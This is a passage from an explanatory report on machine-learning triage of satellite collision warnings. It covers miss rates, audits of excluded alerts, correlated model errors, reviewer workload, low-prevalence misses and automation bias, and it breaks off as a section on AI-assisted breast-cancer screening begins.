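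Human approval is more useful when the other satellite can manoeuvre and its operator has not shared a plan, because an analyst can telephone the operator and learn something that is not in any message. The number of analysts needed would depend on how often such events occur, and SpaceX's reports do not list them separately.

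## Machine-learning filters for collision warnings

The thresholds described so far sort events by their latest Pc or by the highest Pc the data allow. A machine-learning filter is trained on past events to forecast how a new one will develop. With good forecasts, an operator could close harmless events days earlier and start planning for dangerous ones sooner. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in space, suggests that such models are most useful when they improve triage and reduce false urgency. Published filters remove a lot of review work, but their tests contain too few dangerous events to measure their miss rates precisely.

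### Forecasting the final risk

A typical model receives the messages that an operator would have about two days before TCA and predicts the Pc in the last message before the encounter. The last Pc serves as the training target because collisions are far too rare to learn from. Software can look it up for every event a few days later, so the training data take little effort to collect. However, the model learns to predict the last message, including any error in that message's covariance.

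ESA set this task in a public competition in 2019. *Spacecraft collision avoidance challenge* (Uriot, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, 199,082 messages about 15,321 events. The benchmark simply forecast that Pc would not change. Of nearly a hundred teams, only 12 beat it. The winners used a short list of hand-written rules, such as raising the predicted risk of events just below the threshold. When the organisers tried those rules on 505 other random divisions of the data, the rules scored 14% worse than the benchmark, so the winning entry had probably been fitted to the competition's test set. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard learning method, beat the benchmark by an average of 1.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

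Only 30 events ended with a Pc of at least 1e-4, and 131 with at least 1e-5, while 9,505 ended at 1e-30 or lower. The organisers removed the messages that preceded any avoidance manoeuvre, so events in which ESA acted no longer looked dangerous. To get more high-risk examples, they counted every event that ended at 1e-6 or higher, which gave 515. Of these, 216 had messages at the right times for a fair test, and the organisers put 150 of them in the test set, leaving 66 comparable events for training.

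This shortage is called class imbalance. When a model is trained to reduce its average error, getting the rare class right lowers that error very little. Lowering the threshold provides more examples, but most are events that an operator would only watch.

*Safe-event pruning in spacecraft conjunction management* (Henry, Armellin and Gateau, 2023) has the more modest goal of finding events that are safe to drop. Its method compresses each event's data into a few dimensions, groups similar events into clusters and excludes every event outside the clusters marked as high-risk. One setting excluded about half the test events, none of them high-risk, and another excluded 70%, including very few high-risk ones. NASA's plain threshold of 1e-7 left 91% of events unread in the dataset described earlier, but that count used messages from about 12 hours before TCA. Pruning is therefore useful mainly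 if it works days earlier, when the plain threshold still keeps many harmless events open.

### NASA's review of its own attempts

In 2025 NASA reviewed several years of its own experiments with these methods in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*. Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith started from about 450,000 archived cases from 2015 to 2018 and tried clustering, fuzzy logic (which lets an event belong partly to several risk categories) and several kinds of neural network.

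The more sophisticated models had less data to learn from. Most high-risk events come with fewer than seven messages, and most of those with a predicted miss below 5 kilometres have fewer than four. The dataset for the most sophisticated model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which retains information from earlier messages in a sequence, had shrunk to 782 events, 27 of them high-risk.

That network predicted the miss distance an average of 1.8 days before TCA, with an average error of 211 metres and a largest error of 2,480 metres. These errors are large given that, in the earlier example, only a predicted miss below about 610 metres could produce a Pc of 1e-4. The network was least accurate on events whose predicted miss distance fluctuated widely between messages, which are the events where an analyst most needs help.

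A simpler network sorted events into risk classes. Adding more measurements improved it a little, but Mashiku and colleagues call the gain over normal Pc thresholds "extremely marginal". In an earlier experiment, a classifier that used only Pc matched 99.95% of the reference labels, which came from random simulation. None of the five other measures tested, including miss distance, reached 90% by itself. These results suggest that the gain was small because Pc already summarises most of the risk information in the messages the models use.

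Knowing the next tracking update would help, but Mashiku and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict. Space weather makes this harder. In one of their cases, a satellite received an alert on day 2 and the risk had gone by day 3. A solar storm on day 5 changed the orbits and the conjunction came back, with one day left to plan a manoeuvre. Closing the event on day 3 would have been correct on the evidence available then, but a filter that did so would have excluded a dangerous event unless it kept scoring new messages.

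The review concludes that these models are not ready to assess risk or support manoeuvre decisions, but might help identify which events deserve an analyst's attention. That is a sensible limit if the model only reorders the queue or adds events to those that Pc has already flagged, because its mistakes then waste analysts' time. If the model can also remove events from the queue, it is in effect assessing risk, and no analyst will review the events it wrongly removes.

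Mashiku and colleagues also want models that let operators see the reasons for a result. *Real-time triage of satellite conjunction messages* (2026), published in July, proposes an explainable framework on the grounds that physics-based models take too much computing to sort alerts in real time. But speed is a weak reason to replace the usual threshold, because the flat-plane Pc is quick to calculate, whereas the random simulations take too long for routine screening.

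### A filter that excludes 857 of 1,039 cases

In *Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model for a CDM-Based Conjunction Analysis Framework*, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026) report one of the newest results, from September. They used real messages received by TÜBİTAK UZAY, a Turkish space research institute. Their model predicts the Pc in the next message about an event, not the final one, and they count a Pc of 1e-6 or more as risky.

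The model represents each message by 44 numbers, of which 31 come straight from the message and 13 are derived from it, such as the trend in Pc. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) detects changes between neighbouring messages, and a transformer then weights each message in the sequence. Tok and colleagues trained the model on 856 events and tested it on 133 others.

They present the model as an aid to planning, but their results also show what would happen if an operator used it as a filter and reviewed only the cases it predicted to be risky:

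| | Next message risky | Next message not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 130 | 52 | 182 |
| Excluded | 23 | 834 | 857 |
| Total | 153 | 886 | 1,039 |

The filter would cut reviews by 82%, and 71% of the cases sent to analysts would be risky. It would exclude 23 risky cases, which are only 2.7% of the excluded cases but 15% of all risky cases (the miss rate).

The 1,039 cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 133 events, about eight cases each, and one difficult event can produce several misses. Counted by event, the model sends 18 to review and excludes 115, including 3 of the 16 risky ones. That is a miss rate of 19%, but with so few risky events the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 46%.

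A miss here is less serious than it would be in a forecast of the final risk. If the software keeps the event open, the model can still catch it at the next message, which often arrives within about eight hours. A miss causes harm when it occurs at the last message before the commitment point, because no later message can correct it in time.

The risk from the 23 misses also depends on how far above 1e-6 their Pc was, but Tok and colleagues do not list those values. In one of their published examples, the model predicted a Pc of 1.95e-5 and the next value was 1.23e-4. They count this as a success because both values are above 1e-6, but an operator who relied on the forecast would have expected the event to stay below the usual threshold for a manoeuvre.

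They also give no comparison with the benchmark from ESA's competition, which assumes that the next Pc will equal the latest one. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the 85% detection rate comes from the model and how much comes from most events staying on the same side of 1e-6 from one message to the next.

The filter's results would change with the share of risky events in an operator's alerts. Risky events make up 15% of this test but only 3.4% of ESA's data, by the same threshold. If the filter kept its error rates on 10,000 events with ESA's mix, it would flag about 286 of the 336 risky events and raise about 567 false alarms. Only a third of the reviewed events would then be risky, compared with 71% in the test. The filter would miss 50 risky events among more than 9,000 excluded ones. Only 0.5% of the excluded events would be risky, a smaller share than in the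 test, although the miss rate would be the same.

### How a model can be 99.44% accurate and find nothing

A very accurate filter may be useless when dangerous events are rare. In *Machine learning-based risk classification of space debris conjunction events*, Kalyanaraman, Ansuman and colleagues worked in 2026 with 2,531 events, 12 of which had a Pc above 1e-4. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each event. It was right 99.44% of the time but found none of the risky events in the test. Calling every event in the full dataset safe would be right 99.5% of the time.

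They then made two changes. The first was to add artificial risky examples to the training data with a method called SMOTE, which takes a real risky event x, finds a similar one x′ and creates a new point between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1

The second was to lower the number of votes needed to call an event risky. They chose the cut-off using the F2 score, which weights recall (the share of risky events that the model flags) more heavily than precision (the share of flagged events that are risky).

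The revised model found every risky event in the test, but its accuracy fell to 95.12%. Its precision was 15%, so it raised nearly six false alarms for each risky event. The paper's figures for false alarms are inconsistent. The test set held about 760 events, about four of them risky, so a precision of 15% implies about 23 false alarms. The accuracy figure implies about 37, and the number stated in the text is 11. Even with 37 false alarms, analysts would have to read only about 5% of the events.

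The perfect recall is doubtful because it rests on about four events. The artificial examples do not make it more reliable, since they appear only in the training data and are interpolated between about eight real ones. The model also uses the message closest to TCA to classify whether Pc exceeds 1e-4. That message already contains Pc, so comparing it directly with 1e-4 would produce no mistakes. The study demonstrates class imbalance well, but it leaves open whether a model can identify a dangerous event early.

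Kalyanaraman and colleagues nevertheless outline a system in which the model sorts 10,000 messages and stores 9,500 as safe. More detailed calculations would then reduce the other 500 to about 50 for analysts to review. The researchers plan further tests using operators' real decisions and outcomes. The system would need these tests before being used to store 95% of messages unread.

### Simulated collisions and human labels

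Researchers can work around the shortage by simulating dangerous events. For *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations* (2025), Ravi, Frueh and colleagues simulated 8,000 close approaches. Half were collisions, defined as a true miss distance of less than 50 metres, and the rest missed by up to 500 metres. They also simulated the radar tracking, so the predicted positions contained errors and improved with each update. An LSTM network took three messages as input, the last from about a day and a half before TCA, and output a decision on whether to manoeuvre.

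It found 93% of the collisions, and 84% of its alarms were correct. In a test set of 1,600 events, it missed about 56 collisions and raised about 142 false alarms. The precision is that high only because half the events were collisions. If one close approach in 1,000 were a collision, the same error rates would produce about 190 false alarms for every collision found. The simulation also included no forces beyond those in the orbit model, so it contained nothing like the solar storm in NASA's example. The 7% miss rate is therefore probably optimistic for real satellites.

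Analysts' decisions are another possible source of training labels, but analysts disagree. Ravi and colleagues gave six analysts from five organisations 30 high-risk events adapted from ESA's competition data. The most cautious analyst chose to manoeuvre in 17 events and the least cautious in one. Two of the analysts made the same choice in only 37% of the events. A model trained on one person's decisions would learn that person's risk tolerance along with any skill.

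For each analyst, the team also wrote a set of rules that reproduced all 30 of that analyst's decisions. On the simulated test set, these rules missed 49% to 72% of the collisions. Ravi and colleagues suggest that such rules might be useful as a first filter to remove events that are unlikely to become critical, but the rules would have to miss far fewer collisions before an operator could use them to exclude any events.

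Sanchez and Vasile (2024), in *Robust classification with belief functions and deep learning*, take their labels from the six evidence classes used in the Swarm-A study. This avoids most of the heavy computation, but the models can learn any excess caution in the classification scheme.

### Auditing the alerts that nobody reads

An operator who uses a filter needs to know how often it excludes a dangerous event. A test without a single miss is encouraging, but it shows much less than people tend to assume. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of testing n independent dangerous events without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that still fits such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

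(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good once n reaches about 30, and the values below are exact:

| Dangerous events tested, none missed | The miss rate could still be | Where this number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | The random-forest test, approximately |
| 27 | 10.5% | High-risk events in NASA's 782 |
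| 30 | 9.5% | ESA's events of 1e-4 or more, 2015–2019 |
| 150 | 2.0% | High-risk events in ESA's test set |
| 299 | 1.0% | The number needed to show 99% sensitivity |

Mashiku and colleagues report that one of their classifiers found every event with a Pc above 1e-8. If the test contained only the 27 high-risk events, that result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 10%. Roughly the same would be true of a filter that caught all 30 of ESA's most serious events. ESA took more than four years to collect those events, so at that rate it would need about 40 years to collect the 299 required to show 99% sensitivity with no misses. With one miss, it would need 473. Operators could reach these numbers much sooner by pooling their events.

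These figures concern dangerous events that were already identified. In daily use, an operator has many excluded alerts and does not know which, if any, are dangerous. Analysts can check a random sample and use the same formula, but the result then applies to the share of excluded alerts that are dangerous, which can be tiny even when the miss rate is high.

Suppose a filter excludes 100,000 alerts a year and correctly flags 500 dangerous ones. If analysts check 300 random exclusions and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the exclusions are dangerous. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 alerts, so the filter could be missing two-thirds of all dangerous alerts. To show that it misses only about 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out more than about five dangerous alerts among the exclusions. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of five, they would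 need to check 45% of the exclusions, which would take 7,500 hours at ten minutes per alert.

Small random samples can still expose a filter that is failing badly. In the Turkish results, 23 of the 857 excluded cases were risky. A random check of 50 excluded cases would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one, and a check of 100 about a 94% chance. Finding one would have been enough to show that the filter was not safe to use without a backup.

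Conjunctions allow a check that requires much less work. Software can keep calculating Pc for every excluded event and report each one that later rises above the threshold, so analysts spend no time on the check until an event is reported. However, this relies on the later messages being accurate. If the covariance is wrong throughout, as it was in the military's data before the Iridium collision, the first and last Pc will both be low and the software will report nothing.

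Analysts can then focus on exclusions that the automatic check is likely to get wrong, such as events with very large uncertainties, no recent message or a Pc just under the cut-off. Checking these finds more problems per hour than checking a random sample. The operator has to record how likely each alert was to be chosen, because otherwise the results can't be used to produce an estimate for all excluded alerts. Analysts also still need to check a smaller random sample of the remaining exclusions, since some failures will be of a kind nobody expected.

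The auditor should sample by event, because several messages about the same conjunction are not independent checks. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the dangerous events they see, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(0.8n). The result holds only for the conditions in which the sample was taken, so a new version of the model, a new radar or a rise in solar activity is a reason to repeat the audit.

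### When two models agree and are both wrong

Another way to choose alerts for review is to run two different models and send an alert to a person when the models disagree. This takes little extra work and seems sensible, because disagreement is a sign of a difficult case. But when both models make the same mistake, they agree, so the alert is not sent for review.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two models were both wrong about the same computer-security alert. They used 82,332 records of network traffic, each with a known severity from normal to high. One model was a random forest, and the other rated each record based on the five most similar past records. Each was wrong a little under 20% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records. They were both wrong on 13.4%, about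 three and a half times as many.

The system's combined rating was wrong on 17,000 records, and the two models agreed on 57.2% of these. The most dangerous errors were ratings below an alert's true severity. When the models disagreed, the system used the more severe rating. This left 1,793 dangerous under-ratings, and the models had agreed on 90.6% of them.

The 90.6% needs careful interpretation because choosing the more severe rating removes most of the errors on which the models disagree, so those left are bound to be mainly shared ones. The study's other figures imply that averaging the two models would have left about 3,950 under-ratings, with the models agreeing in roughly 41% of them. Disagreement therefore helped to remove more than half of these dangerous errors, but it could not flag the 1,625 on which the models agreed.

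When McDonnell and colleagues enlarged the random forest from 200 trees to 500 and adjusted its inputs, its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%. But the two models disagreed less often, and the system's rate of dangerous under-ratings rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. Replacing the second model with a different type reduced under-ratings on the security data but increased them on a set of hospital records, where the new model tended to make the same errors as the forest. Operators therefore have to measure how often two models fail together, rather than assume that different methods will fail on different cases.

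The team added a rule that sent an alert to a person when both models rated it as normal but their combined probabilities were not clear-cut. This meant reviewing 6.8% of all records. If the analysts judged every case correctly, the reviews would have caught roughly 400 more under-ratings, about one for every 14 reviews. That is a reasonable return, but about 1.7% of all records would still have been rated too low.

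ESA's competition produced a similar result for conjunctions. The ten best teams used methods ranging from hand-written rules to neural networks, and all ten missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events. A rule that escalated events on which the ten models disagreed would have excluded all 11. Uriot and colleagues found that Pc in these events had jumped from very low to high in the last two days, with no earlier trend that a model could have used. The tracking data for these events did have unusually large uncertainties, so an operator could have kept them on the watchlist for that reason alone. A second source of tracking data would be a better check than an eleventh model, because it could reveal an error in the messages that all the models used.

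## How workload and rare targets affect the people who review alerts

Sending an alert to a reviewer reduces risk only if the reviewer recognises the danger. The triage threshold also determines how many alerts each reviewer gets and how rare real dangers are among them. Experiments in other fields suggest that both affect how much reviewers miss.

### Choosing which cases to hand to a person

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, tested a way to divide work between a classifier and a person whose accuracy falls as the workload rises. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and labelled moving objects as hostile or non-hostile. They could click on an object to see its speed, altitude, origin and other details, and the researchers gave them a decision tree for choosing a label from these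 details. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of non-hostile ones.

A first experiment measured accuracy at different workloads. Each participant did 24 two-minute rounds, six at each workload of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. If any objects remained when time ran out, the software labelled them at random. The team recruited 28 adults through public advertisements and kept the results of the 18 who had completed at least 55% of their tasks. Their hit and false-alarm rates were within 10 percentage points of the predictions of a simple model, in which a person spends 12 seconds on each object, finishes at most ten, and the software labels the rest at random.

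The referral rule uses these rates. For each object, the classifier estimates the probability p that it is hostile. A missed hostile object costs 12 points, a false alarm costs 8, and a correct label costs nothing. The value of referring an object when the person has w objects in total is:

Referral index = min(12p, 8(1 − p)) − [12p × miss rate(w) + 8(1 − p) × false-alarm rate(w)]

The first term is the expected cost if the classifier decides, choosing the label with the lower expected cost. The bracket is the expected cost if the person decides. For each possible workload w, the software adds up the w highest indices, then chooses the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected cost.

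The 12-second model gives these values:

| Objects in two minutes | Hits | False alarms | Index at p = 40% | Index at p = 20% | Index at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 4.6% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 3.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 2.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

The classifier in the experiment caught 81% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. With 15 objects, the person in this model does slightly worse than the classifier on both measures.

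Suppose that a batch contains six objects with p at 40%, six at 20% and eighteen at 5%. The classifier alone has an expected loss of 54 points. If people stayed equally accurate at any workload, referring all 30 objects to them would be best and would reduce the loss by 37.6 points. Under the 12-second model, referring ten is best and reduces the loss by 30.9 points. Referring 15 reduces it by only 15.8, and referring all 30 increases it by 37.5.

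Much of that loss comes from the random labels given to unfinished objects. If the classifier labeled those objects instead, referring all 30 would still save 12.5 points. That is less than half of what ten well-chosen referrals save, because the person would review an arbitrary ten objects rather than the ten most useful.

In a second experiment, Kaza and colleagues compared their index rule with a "blind" policy, which chose the best fixed workload from average accuracy but picked the objects at random. They recruited 15 new participants, kept 14, and applied both policies to the same 12 batches of 30 objects. The blind policy referred seven objects per batch. The index rule averaged about six to eight and rarely referred more than nine. Its costs were significantly lower than the blind policy's (paired test, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

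Since the workloads were similar, the improvement came mainly from choosing better cases rather than giving people fewer. Random selection is also a weak baseline. In computer simulations, a policy that referred a fixed number of tasks, chosen by their index, did almost as well as the full rule. A team that wants predictable shifts could therefore fix the number of referrals and lose little performance.

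The experiment probably understates the effect of overload, because the researchers excluded ten of the first 28 participants for finishing too little, and an operations team cannot exclude its slowest analysts. It may also overstate the value of referral for conjunctions, because the researchers deliberately gave the classifier a simpler decision tree than the participants had, whereas a conjunction analyst often reads the same messages as the software. Referral helps most when the analyst can add information, for example by requesting more tracking or calling the other operator.

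The index is highest where the classifier's two options have the same expected loss, which is at p = 40% with these losses. A manoeuvre threshold of 1e-4 implies that a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. The same rule would therefore send analysts the events with collision probabilities near 1e-4 and leave software to handle those far above or below it.

### When more review produces more misses

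A computer-security simulation from September 2026 seems to show that review itself can be harmful. In Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, three layers of detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless activity. Analysts review a random share r of the alerts. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless alerts. Software acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews:

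Detection = 0.984 × [0.90r + (1 − r)]

False alarms reaching action = 0.143 × [0.05r + (1 − r)]

The last two columns below apply the results to 10,000 cases, of which 2% are attacks, as in the simulation:

| Alerts reviewed | Detection | False alarms reaching action | Attacks missed | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 6 | 1,235 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 8 | 1,068 |
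| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 23 | 69 |

More review leads to more misses here because an analyst can only cancel an action that the software would otherwise have taken. The analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly cancelling the response to each real attack they review, while the software responds to every attack that isn't reviewed.

That result depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. At most satellite operators, an unreviewed alert leads to no action. Detection would then be 0.984 × 0.90r, where r is the share of alerts reviewed. It would rise from about 11% when analysts review 12% of alerts to about 89% when they review all of them, so analysts with the same accuracy would reduce misses. Starlink's automatic manoeuvres resemble the simulated system, whereas ESA's process resembles one in which unreviewed alerts lead to no action.

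Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is somewhere between none and all. Their equations do not support this, because detection and false alarms both change linearly with r, so any fixed weighting of the two favors either full review or none. Leaving aside analysts' time, full review is better if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 false alarms, and no review is better if it does more.

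When accuracy falls with workload, as it did in the radar experiment, an intermediate level of review can be best. The simulation holds analysts' accuracy at 90% regardless of workload, a limitation that Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is reasonable if a company hires about eight times as many analysts to review every alert, but not if it gives its existing analysts eight times as many alerts.

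### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a laboratory baggage-screening task, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of cancers added to their normal work but 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory session where half the cases were positive.

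Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were playing for fun, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how trained staff with real responsibilities would perform.

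*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, which increased misses and usually reduced false alarms. Rarity did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from other items. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The estimated average increase in the evidence people demanded is probably too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

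The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. Conjunction analysts may be in a similar position, since almost every event they follow ends with the satellites passing safely.

However, reviewing a conjunction is not much like searching a crowded picture, because analysts know which two objects are involved and have a calculated Pc. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, making a category rarer has the opposite effect, and people apply it more broadly. The laboratory results are a reason to measure analysts' miss rates, but they do not predict those rates.

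Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 members of the public to look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If attention also wanders this way in operations, shorter review sessions could help without changing the alert threshold.

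### Remedies that worked and remedies that failed

Telling or forcing people to search more carefully has mostly failed to help them find rare targets. Wolfe's team tried seven changes, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of these, only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets. These bursts also raised false alarms. Other researchers used eye tracking to tell people which parts of the display they had not looked at, and this did not help either.

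A newer version of the successful method mixes known targets into the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested 102 undergraduates who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed 50 extra "probe" trials into 250 ordinary ones. Each probe contained a T, which the display circled after the student answered. These students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The other students received the extra trials in one block and improved by a similar amount.

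When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit of the probes depended on how often each letter appeared in them. A conjunction team that inserted only fast, well-tracked encounters as tests might therefore do little to help analysts recognise a slow encounter or one with a doubtful covariance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over double screening, which uses a second reader.

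Inserted cases also measure how much reviewers miss, but it is difficult to keep a fictitious alert from causing a real action. In the radiology experiment, the software revealed that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A satellite team would need a similar safeguard to reveal the test before anyone planned a manoeuvre or contacted another operator.

Changing the question reviewers are asked can also help them notice rare targets. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, 125 adults in three experiments were asked to pick the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues point out that this method selects an item even when no target is present, and that the tendency returned in another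 study when people then had to decide whether the selected item was a real target. Ranking the day's conjunctions from most to least worrying might help analysts notice a dangerous one, but somebody must still decide whether to move the satellite.

### How exclusion changes the queue

Automated exclusion makes dangerous alerts less rare among those that remain. If a filter excludes a share e of harmless alerts and a share m of dangerous ones, the odds that a remaining alert is dangerous are:

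Odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − e)

Escalating only some events can greatly raise the proportion that lead to a manoeuvre. In ESA's record for Swarm-A, the satellite manoeuvred for two of 36,072 events, or about one in 18,000. Among the 20 events that ESA escalated, the proportion was one in ten.

Whether exclusion reduces total misses depends on the share of dangerous alerts the filter discards, m. If reviewers miss a share v of dangerous alerts in the full queue and v′ in the filtered one, exclusion reduces total misses when m + (1 − m)v′ is less than v. With Wolfe's figures of 30% for v and 7% for v′, the filter could discard almost a quarter of the dangerous alerts and still leave fewer misses. This limit is optimistic because it assumes that the cases left in the filtered queue are no harder than those in the full queue.

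In practice they usually are harder. Consider an invented queue of 10,000 alerts:

| Type of alert | Before filtering | After filtering | Minutes each | Wrongly flagged by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmless | 9,500 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Harmless but suspicious | 480 | 480 | 10 | 20% |
| Dangerous | 20 | 19 | 10 | – |

The filter raises the share of dangerous alerts from 0.2% to 3.8%. It removes 95% of the alerts but cuts review time by only about two-thirds, because the remaining alerts take longer to review. Analysts' false-alarm rate rises from about 1% to 20%, even though their judgement has not changed and the number of false alarms falls from about 106 to 96. A manager who saw only the rates might wrongly conclude that the filter had made analysts careless.

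The filter in this example loses one dangerous alert in 20. If reviewers missed 30% of dangerous alerts before, their miss rate has to fall to about 26% to make up for it. The miss rate falls when dangerous alerts make up a larger share of what reviewers see, but fatigue from a day of nothing but difficult cases could raise it. If software also handles the most obvious dangers, reviewers no longer see the dangerous alerts they find easiest, so their miss rate can rise even if they miss no more alerts than before.

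A second reviewer may help less with such a queue than expected. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so another look has a good chance of finding them. It also found that people tend to miss hard-to-see targets repeatedly. If a misleading covariance makes a conjunction look safe, a second analyst with the same data may well make the same mistake.

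### When the machine has already called a case safe

A software label can influence the person who checks it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes a pilot study in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without results they believed came from an AI system. For four cases of real disease, the researchers set the AI result to "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cases without the AI result and 33.0% with it in the worst condition. They missed 26.7% and 20.7% in two other conditions, which changed whether the result would stay on file or how the display marked the image. Four cases are too few to give a precise rate, but misses rose significantly in all three conditions with an AI result.

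Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated ratings. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received supposed AI ratings of mammograms. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Radiologists might react differently to a system they had used for months or one that made far fewer mistakes.

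Software can still help reviewers despite these results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that included students, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points. Such feedback improves average accuracy when the software is usually right, but it makes reviewers less accurate on the cases the software gets wrong. In an audit of excluded alerts, those are the cases the auditor needs to find.

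Auditors should therefore not know which alerts the software closed. A team can mix excluded conjunctions with escalated ones, hide the risk level and ask analysts to judge them all the same way. The analysts would still need Pc and the covariances, so the software's assessment would remain partly visible.

### What nobody has measured in conjunction analysts

Research on satellite operators has not yet filled this gap. Anderson raised the issue in 2020 in *Alarm Fatigue as an Operational Safety Concern for Space Traffic Controllers*, and MITRE's *Human Factors for Space Operators* (2025) notes that commercial space operations lack the institutional frameworks that aviation uses to manage fatigue and human error. A human-in-the-loop experiment in *Cognitive Systems Engineering Applied to Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness* concerned sensor scheduling, not conjunction review.

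The study by Ravi and colleagues involved analysts from satellite organisations, but they saw only high-risk events, and the study did not vary how many they reviewed or how rare the dangerous ones were. No published study appears to have measured how either factor changes conjunction analysts' miss rates.

An operator could run such a test with archived events, hiding the later messages until the analyst had decided. To distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence, the test would need roughly 200 independent judgements of dangerous events at each workload. Five analysts could provide these by judging 40 events each, although more judgements would be needed if they all judged the same events. Finding enough dangerous events would probably require archives from several operators.

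## Breast-cancer screening: scans that no radiologist reads

When software closes a collision alert that no one has read, the operator rarely learns whether that was safe. Breast-screening programmes eventually find out, because most women return for another mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, within one to three years, and cancer registries record the tumours diagnosed in between. A tumour that appears after a clear result and before the next screening is called an interval cancer. Researchers can trace these cancers back to the earlier scans and count the dangerous cases that a filter or a radiologist cleared.

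### Two readers and a score

According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, two radiologists read each scan in most organised European programmes. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) describe the Norwegian process in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. Each radiologist independently rates each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer. If either gives a rating of 2 or more, the scan goes to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of 122,969 examinations, 8.8% went to a meeting and 3.2% led to a recall. Screening found 752 cancers, and 205 interval cancers appeared later.

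Twenty-three percent of the cancers that screening found had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, so the second reading has some value. But more than 99% of scans show no cancer, and most second readings confirm the first.

Several companies sell software that rates how suspicious a scan looks. Most of the studies below used Transpara, which scores scans from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covers about a tenth of screening scans. A programme can use the score to decide whether a scan gets no reader, one reader, two readers or extra assessment such as an MRI. Scans that get no reader correspond to the no-review group, and recall or extra assessment corresponds to escalation. A single reading falls between the two, since a radiologist may read about 50 scans an hour.

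### The first simulations

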